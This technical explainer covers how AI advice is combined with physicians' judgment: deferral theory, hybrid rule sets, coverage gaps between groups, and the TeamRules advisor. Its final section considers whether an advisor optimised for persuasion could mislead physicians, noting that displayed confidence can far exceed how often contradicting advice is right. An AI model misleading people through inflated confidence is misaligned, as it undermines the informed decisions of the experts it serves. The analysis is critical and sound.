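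### Why two good judgments can combine badly

Suppose compliance is no problem and the only aim is to combine the model's judgment with the physician's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that confidence alone is not enough to do this safely. They assume that each party is calibrated, so that, for example, 90 percent of the patients it gives a 90 percent chance of disease have the disease. The following invented counts show the difficulty.

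| Patients | Physician's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease | Patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both parties are calibrated, and each makes five errors alone. Trusting the more confident party produces eight errors, as does averaging their probabilities.

In the theorem, a collaboration strategy C is any fixed function that turns the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of n parties into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call it reliable if, in every possible setting with calibrated parties, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. They proved that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative, meaning that C always follows the classification of one fixed party k when all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (If pₖ is exactly one half, C must always break the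 tie the same way.) The exception arises because a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right and can safely overrule the others, whereas one that gives 0.95 can be wrong.

The theorem applies to strategies that use only the stated probabilities, with no record of how the two parties' errors coincide, so it doesn't rule out useful advice. In the example, past cases would show that none of the patients the parties disagree about is sick, and a strategy that used this fact would make two errors. An advisor trained on a physician's past diagnoses and the true outcomes has this kind of information.

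Nalisnick and colleagues found that a combination can also fail by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an ideal model gives a patient an 80 percent chance of disease, and a physician who is right 80 percent of the time reads the same record and agrees. A standard formula treats the two opinions as independent given the true diagnosis and raises the probability to 94 percent. If the physician saw nothing that the model did not, the correct figure is still 80 percent. The researchers proved that this formula always distorts an ideal model's probabilities when the person's answers carry any information about the truth. When they tested it on image labels from 145 people, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination.

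### What a deferring model needs to know

Handing the whole case to one party avoids double counting, but someone has to choose the party. Nalisnick and colleagues study a selector that sorts cases into groups and estimates the person's accuracy in each. Let D* be the set of cases in which the person is more likely than the model to be right. They prove that the selector achieves the lowest possible error if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate D* from all other cases. In symbols, σ(1_D*) ⊆ σ(Φᵣ), where Φᵣ is the grouping. The theorem assumes that the estimates are correct on average within each group, that the groups can take the model's output into account, and that exact ties almost never occur. As a person's expertise becomes more specialized, the selector needs finer groups, until it contains so much information about the person's judgment that it could almost replace that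 judgment.

A selector that sees only the records can't use information that only the person has, however it groups the records. Suppose a model is correct for 80 percent of a group of patients with identical records. Half the patients tell the physician about a recent injury. The physician is correct for 95 percent of them and 55 percent of the others, an average of 75 percent, so the selector gives every case to the model and the team is correct 80 percent of the time. If the physician handled only the patients who mention an injury, this would rise to 87.5 percent, but the records don't show which patients those are.

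Advising can reach the higher figure if the physician rejects the advice for patients with an injury and accepts it for the others. To do that, the physician must know when the extra information is good, which the theory of deferral doesn't require.

Choosing between the model and the expert for each case can fall short even when the selection is perfect. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible labels, each determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model has access to one fact and the expert to the other, so each is right half the time. A policy that uses the model's fact to choose between them can't be right more than half the time either, while anyone with both facts would always be right. A readable rule could give the expert the missing fact if its conditions include it, whereas a label alone might not.

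### Information that changes no decision

More information improves a decision only if it changes what someone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, work this out for a model that acts by default and may consult a person. Let b be the model's probabilities, a the best action under b, and b′ the probabilities after the person's opinion. Write V(b′) for the expected reward of the best action under b′. Their measure, boundary regret, is

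V(b′) − (expected reward of a under b′)

Boundary regret is the loss from sticking with the original action, a, after hearing the person's opinion. The value of consulting the person has been proved to equal the average boundary regret, so it is zero if no opinion the person might give would make another action better. The result holds for any finite set of actions, provided that the probabilities before and after hearing the person, b and b′, follow the rules of probability exactly. The proof, which was checked by computer, relies on the updated probabilities averaging back to b. Consulting the person therefore doesn't change the average reward of always taking action a, and any gain has to come from switching to another action.

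Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/6. A radiologist's opinion that lowers this probability from 0.7 to 0.3 is highly informative, but the patient still gets treatment. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the same opinion reverses the decision.

Shah and colleagues looked for this effect in existing chest X-ray readings by five radiologists, each on five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they measured whether readings that added more predictive information also had more decision value. When false alarms and misses were weighted equally, this held for all 25, with an average correlation of 0.48. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as misses, 18 of the 25 had no estimated decision value. Even among the cases where model and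 radiologist disagreed most, 97 percent had no estimated decision value. These values come from a statistical model of how each reading should change the probabilities, and no radiologist or hospital changed a decision in the study.

The same logic applies when the roles are reversed and the model advises. A rule that makes a physician less sure of a diagnosis but doesn't change it has no decision value for that patient.

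### Advice that changes what the person knows

All of these theories treat the person's skill as fixed. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, let it grow. Their algorithm chooses which test results a doctor will consider, and the doctor makes the prediction. The true outcome is a weighted sum of independent test results, scaled to have equal variance. Test i has true weight aᵢ, and the doctor believes the weight is hᵢ. Apart from any error in the doctor's baseline estimate, the expected squared error is

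(sum of aᵢ² over the tests left out) + (sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown)

A test therefore helps only if aᵢ² is greater than (aᵢ − hᵢ)². In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Showing no tests gives an error of 0.14, and showing all three raises it to 0.2525, because the doctor badly overrates the most informative one. Leaving that test out is the best choice for a single patient and gives an error of 0.0925.

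If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, an algorithm that shows all three tests teaches the doctor their weights, and the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterward. If the algorithm keeps leaving out the most informative test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Showing all three tests gives a lower total error from the third patient on.

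Noti and colleagues proved that at least one best plan shows the same set of tests every time, so the algorithm never needs to begin with easy tests and switch later. The result holds for any doctor whose squared error about a test's weight shrinks toward zero by a common schedule each time the test is used. The algorithm multiplies the loss t patients ahead by δᵗ, where δ, its patience, lies between 0 and 1. As δ rises or the doctor learns faster, the best set becomes more informative, and for δ close enough to 1 it is the most informative set available. In the example, teaching becomes worthwhile when δ is above 0.64.

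Most of these results assume that the algorithm has the true weights, the doctor's beliefs and the speed of learning, and that the doctor always uses the tests it selects. The doctor's beliefs can also only become more accurate, so the model can't represent a doctor who loses skill by relying on software. Even so, the model shows a drawback of abstaining that a case-by-case calculation leaves out. If an advisor withholds an unfamiliar but accurate rule because the doctor would probably reject it, the doctor may also lose the chance to learn that the rule works.

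## Rule sets that cover only some cases

The theories of deferral apply to any kind of model, but a rule set can leave a case to someone else especially easily, by having no rule that matches it. Some rule sets can't do this because they treat the lack of a match as an answer.

Bayesian Rule Sets, which Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, work this way. They contain only positive rules. In one example, the model predicts that a driver will accept a coupon for a nearby coffee house if either of these rules matches:

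- the driver visits coffee houses at least once a month, has no urgent destination and isn't traveling with children
- the driver visits coffee houses at least once a month and the coupon expires in one day

If a rule set has only positive rules, it predicts "no" for every driver they don't cover. If a physician diagnosed heart disease in a patient no rule covered, the prediction would contradict the diagnosis, and the physician would have no condition to check. Adding negative rules solves this problem because every "yes" and "no" then comes from a rule, and the cases that no rule covers can be left to another decision-maker.

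### Hybrid Rule Sets

Hybrid Rule Sets (HyRS), from which TeamRules takes its practice of applying positive rules first, leave uncovered cases to a black box, a model too complex for people to follow. Wang published this example, trained on a public heart disease dataset:

- **Positive rules:** age under 35 and a maximum heart rate of at least 178; or serum cholesterol of at least 234, an abnormal thallium scan and at least one affected heart vessel → heart disease
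- **Negative rule:** age over 40 and any chest pain type except 4, the code for patients without symptoms → no heart disease
- **Everyone else:** the black box decides

For example, the black box would handle the case of a 38-year-old with a normal scan. A cardiologist might well object to the rule for patients under 35, because healthy young people often reach a heart rate of 178 during exercise.

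Training looks for the rule set with the lowest value of

error rate + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × coverage

The error rate includes the black box's errors on uncovered cases. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, θ₁ is 0.01 and θ₂ is 0.05. Adding a rule then counts the same as making 10 errors, and covering 20 more cases offsets one error. A new rule that covers 300 more cases offsets 15 errors but counts as 10, so it is worth adding if it makes fewer than five more errors on those cases than the black box did.

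A rule that covers very few cases can't repay its cost. Wang used this fact to discard candidate rules before the search, with a lower bound on a rule's support, the number of training cases it covers. For N training cases, the published bounds are:

- positive rules: support ≥ Nθ₁
- negative rules: support ≥ Nθ₁ / (1 − θ₂)

In the example, these bounds come to 10 and about 10.5 cases, which is slightly too strict. Each case a rule covers can both remove one error and add the coverage reward, so the bound that follows from the objective is only Nθ₁ / (1 + θ₂) for both kinds of rule. The difference is tiny when θ₂ is small, but Wang tried values up to 1. If θ₂ is 0.5, the published bound discards any negative rule that covers fewer than 20 cases. But a rule that covers eight cases and corrects the black box on all of them would improve the objective by 0.012, which is more than its penalty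 of 0.01.

Wang then searched the remaining candidates with simulated annealing, a randomized method that adds or removes one rule at a time. The main experiment measured how many cases the rules could take over without lowering overall accuracy. The ranges in this table come from pairing the rules with different black-box models.

| Prediction task | Black-box accuracy | Cases the rules covered at no loss |
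|---|---|---|
| Effects of violence on juveniles | 90–91% | 61–82% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10–26% |
| Positive or negative Yelp reviews | 76% | 43% |

None of these models had more than five rules. In the juvenile data, one negative rule with three conditions about violence and crime among family and friends covered 78 percent of cases. The figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Wang used the same test data to choose the model with the highest coverage and to measure its accuracy.

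Beyond a certain point, covering more cases with rules lowers accuracy. On the juvenile data, accuracy stayed almost level up to about 70 percent coverage and then dropped quickly. In a separate test on 51,228 medical fundraising campaigns, a neural network that used a week of activity data predicted failure with 96 percent accuracy. When seven rules that used only information available at launch replaced the network on 82 percent of the cases, accuracy fell to 77 percent.

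### Putting a person in place of the black box

Training HyRS requires only a record of the black box's past predictions, not access to its internal workings. A physician's past diagnoses can therefore be used instead, and the resulting model keeps the physician's diagnosis wherever no rule matches.

HyRS is still a deferring model, because its rules decide the cases they cover. In an advice system the physician decides those cases too, so coverage has a different value. Suppose the rules cover 60 of 100 patients and agree with the physician on 50 of them. The HyRS objective would reward all 60, because each now has a readable decision. In an objective for advice, the 50 agreements add no reward and the 10 contradictions each carry a penalty of α. Wolczynski and colleagues changed the objective accordingly in TeamRules.

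In *Augmented Fairness*, Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020) had already replaced the black box with a person's decisions, but they let the rules overrule the person. They wanted to correct a biased decision-maker whom no one can retrain. They measured bias as the difference between two groups in the share of deserving people who get a "yes". If a lender approves 80 percent of creditworthy men and 62 percent of creditworthy women, the bias is 0.18.

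Past human decisions often come without the correct answers, and finding those answers may require a panel of experts. The algorithm therefore starts with none and requests a limited number. It keeps a population of rule sets, compares them on error and bias, and combines the better ones into new candidates. At intervals it requests more correct answers, mostly for cases where the leading rule sets' predictions change when the training data change slightly. At the end, the user chooses from a range of rule sets, none of which is worse than another on both error and bias.

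One published rule set predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year:

- **Positive rules:** at least 10 years of education, a degree category other than "some college" and the relationship "wife"; or a PhD and at least 13 years of education → yes
- **Negative rule:** a high school degree and divorced → no
- **Everyone else:** the original decision stands

The bias between men and women fell from 0.18 to 0.04, while the error rate rose from 16 to 17 percent. The model reduced the bias with a rule that uses the word "wife" to pick out married women and gives them all a "yes." A lawyer would find this rule on a first reading, though whether an employer or a lender could lawfully use it is a separate question.

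Wang and Saar-Tsechansky tested the method on three tasks, using income and reoffending data. It gave better combinations of error and bias than an established method that flips decisions at random until the groups match. It worked about as well with 10 percent of the correct answers as with all of them. The "biased person" in every test was a Lasso model, a simple linear model trained on the same data, so the results don't show whether rules can find and correct the biases of real people.

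### Exact search

The published fundraising rule set contains a redundant rule. One rule predicts failure for campaigns launched before the 6th of the month that also meet two other conditions, but another already predicts failure for every campaign launched before the 18th. Removing the narrower rule would avoid its penalty without changing any predictions, so the randomized search did not find the best rule set.

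In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) found that the share of cases HyRS covered varied widely across training runs with identical settings. On US census income data, a small increase in the coverage reward raised coverage from zero to about half. A hospital that wanted rules for 30 percent of its patients could not rely on HyRS to produce them.

Their own method, HybridCORELS, takes minimum coverage as a firm requirement and searches for the best rule list that meets it. A rule list is an ordered set of rules in which the first match decides. The search builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest score that any longer list with the same beginning could achieve:

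(errors so far + unavoidable errors among uncovered cases) / N + λ × (number of rules + 1)

Here λ is the penalty per rule, and unavoidable errors come from people with identical records but different outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01, two rules have already made 120 errors, and 20 more are unavoidable. Any longer list that starts with these two rules has at least three rules, so it must score at least 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. If the search has already found a list that scores 0.15, it can skip all of these longer lists. A search that runs to the end therefore proves that its result is the best possible, but only for the training data and the candidate rules it started with. There were at most 300 candidate rules in these experiments.

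HybridCORELS comes in two versions. The first starts with a trained black-box model and learns rules that can correct its known mistakes. The second learns the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. Only the first suits an advisor to an experienced physician, because the physician's judgment, like the trained model, is already formed.

### Why partial coverage can beat either component

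As with deferral in general, the combination can do better than either component if the rules and their partner make different errors.

Ferry and colleagues add a reason that concerns learning from limited data, and illustrate it with a six-by-six grid. A complex model can answer "yes" or "no" separately in each of the 36 squares, which allows 2³⁶ possible models, or about 69 billion. If the central four-by-four block needs only four answers, one for each quarter, simple rules can handle that block while the complex model handles the other 20 squares. The number of possible models then falls to 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

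With fewer candidates, there is less chance that a bad one fits the training data by luck. If at least one candidate is perfect, a standard result limits that chance to

number of candidates × e^(−εM)

where M is the number of training cases and ε is the error rate that counts as bad. To keep the chance of an error rate above 10 percent below 5 percent, the complex model needs about 280 training cases and the hybrid about 200.

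They also derived a bound that depends on coverage, C. Apart from corrections that matter mainly when C is close to 0 or 1, it is

K × (C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))^M + S × (1 − C + Ce^(−ε))^M

where K is the number of complex models and S the number of simple ones. As coverage rises, the complex model has fewer cases to learn from and the K term grows, while the S term shrinks. The total is lowest at some intermediate coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot." This doesn't prove that a hybrid beats a black box alone. If the black box can also fit the data perfectly, the standard bound for it is at least as tight wherever it is below 1. Ferry and colleagues themselves describe their bound as loose and recommend looking for the best coverage by experiment.

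On the income data and on employment data for Texas, the rules could cover about 70 percent of people with no loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, some hybrids of rules and a black box did better than the black box alone. One hybrid covered 43 percent of defendants with three rules based on age and prior crimes, and was 68.1 percent accurate overall. The improvement appeared mainly when the rules came first and the black box specialized in the remaining cases.

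Exact search usually matched or beat HyRS, though often by only a little. In one comparison on the employment data, HyRS reached 72.8 percent accuracy with 64 percent coverage, while HybridCORELS, which uses exact search, reached 73.7 percent with 73 percent coverage. The argument from limited data is weaker when the rules are paired with a person, such as a physician, whose judgment doesn't come from the training set. The benefit then has to come from the person and the rules making different errors.

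### When a positive and a negative rule both match

In Wang's heart disease model, a 50-year-old with type 2 chest pain, cholesterol of 250, an abnormal scan and one affected vessel matches both a positive rule and the negative rule. The positive rule takes priority, so the model predicts heart disease. Training accounts for this order when counting errors. Giving priority to warnings may be sensible where a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

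The order of the rules does affect how fully each one explains a prediction. A patient who meets the conditions of a positive rule always gets a "yes," so those conditions fully explain it. The negative rule leads to a "no" only when no positive rule also matches. In this model, the complete reason for a "no" is that the patient is over 40, has a chest pain type other than 4, and has at least one of cholesterol below 234, a normal scan, or no affected vessels. A physician who sees only the negative rule gets an incomplete reason.

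Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) studied this problem in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. Two rules have what they call negative overlap if they make different predictions and some possible case matches both. For rules that test whether features have particular values, they proved that a matching rule with no negative overlap is a sufficient reason for the prediction. If no rules in the set have negative overlap and no condition is redundant, the rule is also a minimal reason, meaning that every feature in it is necessary. The rule for people with a PhD and at least 13 years of education is not a minimal reason, because anyone with a PhD has studied that long.

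They then checked rule sets from two common software packages, counting how many pairs of rules with opposite predictions could match the same case. In rule sets from Orange, a general data analysis package, about 50 percent of the pairs could. In those from Boomer, 99 percent could. Boomer's rules overlap by design, since it adds up the votes of many rules to improve accuracy, but a person then can't treat one matching rule as the reason for the result.

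Siala and colleagues found the same problem in Anchors, a method that explains individual predictions of a black-box model with a rule meant to be sufficient for the prediction. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, between 0.25 and 9.4 percent of pairs of rules with opposing predictions overlapped. More accurate models tended to have less overlap.

These percentages count possible cases, including combinations that may not occur in any real patient, so they don't measure how often advice would conflict in practice. The rule sets were also large, averaging 175 rules in Orange and 97 in Boomer. Wang's heart disease model has only two pairs of opposing rules. The rule for patients under 35 can't overlap with a rule for patients over 40, so the only possible conflict is the one that affected the 50-year-old.

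### Unequal coverage between groups

A partial rule set can also cover some groups of people far less than others. An employment model that Ferry and colleagues trained with HyRS has one rule for people in the middle age group who have no cognitive difficulty and another for everyone in the oldest group. Together the rules cover 64 percent of people, but no one in the youngest group.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures such gaps with interpretability coverage disparity, which is the coverage of the best-covered group minus that of the worst-covered group. It ranges from 0, when all groups have the same coverage, to 1, its value in the employment example.

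They compared age, gender and racial groups in the COMPAS, income and employment datasets, using HyRS, both versions of HybridCORELS and a fourth method, Companion Rule Lists. For each method they trained 10,010 models at different levels of coverage, mostly on resampled data, and kept those with nearly the best accuracy for their level. Large gaps between groups appeared in almost every setting, and some were close to 1. In the HyRS models for COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

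The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between 25 and 75 percent of all cases. With the stricter accuracy requirement, this pattern was statistically significant in six to eight of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, depending on the method. The pattern arises partly because overall coverage limits how large the gap can be. If two groups are the same size, the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points when the rules cover 10 percent of everyone, but it can reach 100 points when they cover 50 percent.

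Coverage could also be arbitrary for individuals. At intermediate levels of coverage, a rule applied to many people in some models but not in others that were about equally accurate.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list whose gap between groups exceeds a chosen limit. A limit of 5 percentage points on the training data also produced much smaller gaps on new cases. On COMPAS, accuracy stayed about the same and the rule lists became only slightly longer. Predictions often became more equal between groups as well. Among the COMPAS models with the highest coverage, tightening the limit on the gender gap from 25 to 5 points lowered the average difference between men and women in correctly predicted reoffending from about 0.25 to 0.18. The limit did not make coverage less arbitrary for individuals.

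All of these experiments paired the rules with a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees, and no people took part. The gaps in coverage therefore show who gets a readable decision and who gets an opaque one. If a physician replaced the random forest, the gaps would show which patients' diagnoses can be checked against the rules, and equal coverage might not be the right goal. A physician who misdiagnoses women more often than men might do better with rules that cover more women. Equal coverage could also hide unequal advice, for example if the rules covered 60 percent of both groups but their advice differed from the physician's diagnosis only for men.

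## How TeamRules fits rules to one person

A physician's past diagnoses can replace the black box in HyRS, but they don't show how the physician reacts to advice. TeamRules needs both the diagnoses and the reactions, because the total team loss depends on which contradicting advice the physician will accept. The developer therefore studies the physician before looking for rules.

### Recording decisions and reactions

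The developer starts with a set of past patients whose true diagnoses are on record. The physician's diagnoses of these patients come either from old files or from having the physician work through the cases again. Wolczynski and colleagues also ask the physician for a confidence rating on each case. For some patients, the physician then sees trial advice and accepts or rejects it, when nobody's care depends on the answer.

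The rules don't exist yet, so the trial advice has to come from another model. In the simulations for the 2024 version, Wolczynski and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gave a recommendation and a confidence level but no rule.

The developer fits an acceptance model to the responses. The researchers used XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In the 2024 version, the model estimates the acceptance probability p from the physician's confidence and the confidence displayed with the advice. For example, it might estimate that a physician accepts 60 percent of contradictions displayed with 90 percent confidence when 70 percent sure, but only 20 percent of them when 95 percent sure.

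These estimates apply to rule-based advice only if the physician reacts to the two confidence levels alone. The simulated physicians did because the researchers programmed them to. A real physician who reads "age over 55 and chest pain during exercise" may find the reason convincing or absurd, whatever confidence percentage appears next to it.

### Finding candidate rules

Next, a rule-mining program searches the training data for combinations of conditions that could serve as rules. It produces separate pools of positive and negative candidates. In the 2024 version, a rule can have up to four conditions.

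The published settings for this step almost certainly swap two values. The method defines β₀ as the number of candidate rules and β₂ as the minimum support, the number or share of training cases a rule must cover. The appendix sets β₀ to 0.05 and β₂ to 10,000, but the number of rules can't be 0.05, and no rule can cover 10,000 patients when the heart disease training set has 505. The same appendix gives 5 percent as the usual minimum support, and in notes on the HyRS code, Wang suggests a minimum of 5 or 10 percent and a pool of 5,000 or 10,000 rules. The 2022 paper has the same swap. Anyone rebuilding the method should use 10,000 candidates and a minimum support of 5 percent, which is 26 patients in the heart disease data.

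### One step of the search

The search begins with an empty rule set. The physician decides every case alone, so the starting loss is simply the physician's own errors. The algorithm then repeats these steps 2,000 times:

1. Draw one training patient at random, favoring patients who add more to the loss.
2. Change the rule set to suit that patient. If a rule gives the patient wrong advice, cut or replace it. If the physician is wrong and no rule matches, add a rule that recommends the true diagnosis.
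3. Recalculate the loss over all training patients.
4. Keep the change or undo it.

The draw directs the search toward errors that the rules don't yet address. Suppose α is 0.1 and p is 0.6. A wrong diagnosis that no rule contradicts has a loss of 1. If a rule contradicts it correctly, the expected loss is 0.4 plus 0.1 for the disagreement. The algorithm ignores the 0.1 when it draws, because a contradiction doesn't need fixing if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the disagreement adds. The algorithm is therefore 2.5 times as likely to draw the unaddressed error. It never draws a correct diagnosis that no rule contradicts, because that diagnosis has no loss.

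Now suppose the algorithm adds a candidate rule that contradicts the physician on 10 training patients and is right about 8 of them. Patients on whom the rule and the physician agree don't affect the result. If the physician sees the advice for all 10 patients and is equally likely to accept it each time, the expected change is:

| Acceptance probability | α | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Reconciliation cost, in errors | Net gain |
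|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | −1.8 |

The rule is equally accurate in all three rows. It is clearly worth adding for a physician who accepts most advice, barely worth adding for a skeptical one, and harmful for a skeptical physician in a busy clinic. Two cardiologists in the same hospital could therefore get different rule sets and different advice about the same patient.

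### Keeping some changes that make things worse

An algorithm that kept only improvements could get stuck. Suppose one broad rule reduces errors by 2, while two narrower rules in its place would reduce them by 3, but adding either narrower rule alongside the broad one would reduce them no further. To reach the better pair, the search must first remove the broad rule, which temporarily increases the loss.

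Simulated annealing gets around this by sometimes keeping a harmful change. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets atoms settle into a stable arrangement. The algorithm always keeps a change that lowers the loss, and it keeps one that raises the loss with probability

exp(−increase in loss / temperature)

The temperature at step t of T is C₀^(t/T). With C₀ = 0.01 and T = 2,000, it falls from 1 to 0.01. The following table shows the chance of keeping a change that raises the loss by 0.1, as a single contradiction does, and the chance of keeping the rule in the last row above, which raises the loss by 1.8.

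| Step | Temperature | Loss rises by 0.1 | Loss rises by 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 90% | 17% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 37% | almost 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The search therefore explores freely at first and accepts almost only improvements by the end. As with HyRS, there is no proof that it finds the best rule set.

The printed algorithm also has a small flaw. It saves a rule set whenever that set improves on the one just before it, even if the search has already found a better one. If the loss goes from 48 to 49 and then to 48.5, the third rule set replaces the first as the saved one, even though its loss is higher. The low temperature limits the damage late in the search, and a developer can avoid the flaw altogether by comparing each new rule set with the saved one.

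### From a matching rule to advice on the screen

When a new patient arrives, the physician records a diagnosis and a confidence rating, and the software looks for a matching rule. If it finds one, it can give advice, but the 2024 version shows that advice only if the expected team loss is lower with it than without it.

A second XGBoost model, trained to predict the diagnosis from the patient's record, estimates q, the chance that the contradicting advice is right. The acceptance model estimates p. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the test is the break-even inequality p(2q − 1) > α.

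This changes the last row of the worked example. With p at 0.2 and α at 0.3, even advice that is certain to be right can't pass the value test. The software would withhold the advice for all 10 patients, so adding the rule would change nothing. The 2024 version also applies the test during training, so the search would count no loss for this rule.

If a patient matches both a positive and a negative rule, the software tests only the positive advice and shows nothing if that advice fails. Advice that agrees with the physician also fails if the formula is taken literally, because the test requires the expected loss to fall and this advice leaves it unchanged. Physicians would then see only advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

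The screen displays the rule's precision as its confidence. If several rules with the same recommendation match, it displays the highest precision among them. Adding a rule can therefore raise the displayed confidence in cases that another rule already covered, making physicians more likely to accept the recommendation. The precision can be based on few patients, which makes it uncertain. A rule that is right about 24 of 26 training patients has a precision of 92 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 98 percent. Selecting the rules that look best from thousands of candidates also inflates their precision.

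### What changed between the two versions

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance depends on | The case and the person's confidence | The person's confidence and the displayed confidence |
| Loss after rejected advice | Left out of training | Included |
| Test before showing advice | Acceptance probability of at least 0.5 | Lower expected team loss |
| Same test during training | No | Yes |
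| Separate model of the outcome | No | Yes |
| Search steps | 500 | 2,000 |

Including rejected advice changes which patients the search concentrates on. If a physician would accept a contradiction of an error only 20 percent of the time, the 2022 version gives that error a weight of 0.2 in the draw, so the search mostly ignores it. The 2024 version gives it the full weight of 1 as long as no rule addresses it. The full weight makes sense when acceptance depends on the advice, because a more precise rule might still change the physician's mind.

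Using the same test in training and in practice also removes a mismatch in the older algorithm, which chose rules partly for advice that would be hidden in use. Suppose a rule correctly contradicts the physician on 10 patients, with an acceptance probability of 0.6 for five of them and 0.3 for the other five. With α at 0.1, the 2022 training loss counts a gain of 3 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5 errors avoided. In use, the cutoff hides the advice for the last five patients, so the actual gain is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

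The improvements made the method less readable. The 2022 version needs one boosted-tree model to determine when to withhold advice, and the 2024 version needs two.

### What a user can and can't check

Rules faithfully represent how the model reaches its recommendation, which is why Wolczynski and colleagues chose them. A physician can compare a rule's conditions with the patient's record, check how many training patients the rule covered, and read the whole rule set before using it.

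But nothing in the objective keeps the rule set short. HyRS has a penalty for each rule, while the TeamRules loss counts only wrong decisions and contradictions. Adding a redundant rule leaves the loss unchanged, and the annealing formula keeps any change that doesn't increase the loss. A rule set could therefore collect rules that add reading time without improving the advice.

Silence is much harder to check, because it can also depend on the two boosted-tree models, which the physician never sees.

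The acceptance model has only two inputs in the 2024 version, the physician's confidence and the displayed confidence, so a developer could fairly easily print its estimates as a grid. Physicians could then see the predictions about their own behavior and object to any that are wrong. The outcome model uses the patient's whole record and adds up the outputs of many trees, so no such grid can show how it works. A log of withheld advice, with the reasons for withholding it, would at least let a hospital review these cases later.

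The outcome model also weakens a main argument for rules, that experts can correct them. In the pneumonia example, a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Suppose doctors replaced that rule with one that recommends treating asthma patients as high-risk. An outcome model trained on the same records would probably have learned the original pattern too, but in a form the doctors couldn't read. It would assign the corrected advice a high probability of being wrong, and the value test would withhold it. To make the correction work, the developer would have to change the outcome model as well, or exempt the edited rule from the test.

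### What the method asks of an expert

Experts routinely make diagnoses but rarely record how sure they are. At one minute per case, a physician would need more than eight hours to rate their confidence for 505 heart disease patients. At the same pace, the 6,120 training cases in the 2024 version's loan dataset would take 102 hours. A developer could use fewer cases, but the rules would then be based on less evidence. Experts must also keep rating their confidence after training, because the acceptance model needs a rating for each new patient.

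Trial advice is an inefficient source of data because only cases where the model contradicts the physician show whether the physician accepts advice. If the trial model disagrees with the physician on a quarter of patients, 200 trial cases produce 50 usable responses. These have to cover every combination of high and low confidence for the physician and the model. A hospital with 20 cardiologists would have to repeat the trial for each of them.

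In 2022, Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledged that experiments with real experts would require "extended engagements" and called for quicker ways to learn how a person responds to advice. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no prior information about the person. It uses contextual bandits, methods that try an option, observe the result and adjust the next choice. This avoids a long trial phase, but the tool has to learn from people's decisions as they make them, so in a hospital some of its early choices would affect real patients.

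A physician may also come to trust the software after a few good warnings, or stop reading its advice after several bad ones. The 2024 version allows for this by collecting new data periodically. Ordinary use can't supply all of that data, because the software records responses only to the advice it shows. If it underestimates how often a confident physician accepts contradictory advice, it withholds that advice and never gets the responses that would correct the estimate. To get those responses, the hospital would have to run new trial sessions or show some advice that fails the value test.

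### Whether convincing advice can mislead

In the 2024 version, the search can favor a rule because the physician is more likely to believe it. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that advice must be both accurate and "inherently" persuasive, since a correct warning that the physician rejects takes time without fixing anything. One objection is that an algorithm rewarded for changing people's minds may learn to mislead them.

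The method has some protection against this. The displayed confidence has to equal the rule's precision, so the algorithm can't set it arbitrarily. When the loss weights all errors equally, making wrong advice convincing doesn't lower the loss, because every error the physician accepts adds to it. The value test can withhold a persuasive rule if the outcome model predicts that the rule is wrong about a particular patient. A developer can also test the finished advisor on patients with confirmed diagnoses and discard it if the physician does better alone.

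These safeguards prevent the algorithm from using a made-up confidence figure, but the figure can still mislead because precision also counts the patients on whom the rule and the physician agree. Rule A in the earlier example would appear with 80 percent confidence, even though it was right in only 17 percent of the cases where it contradicted a skilled physician.

The same gap appeared in the simulation where a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm. The contradictions had an average displayed confidence of about 87 percent, but only 35 percent were right. A physician who shared those priorities might accept a warning that is right 35 percent of the time, but should know that figure when deciding, and the screen would show a much higher one.

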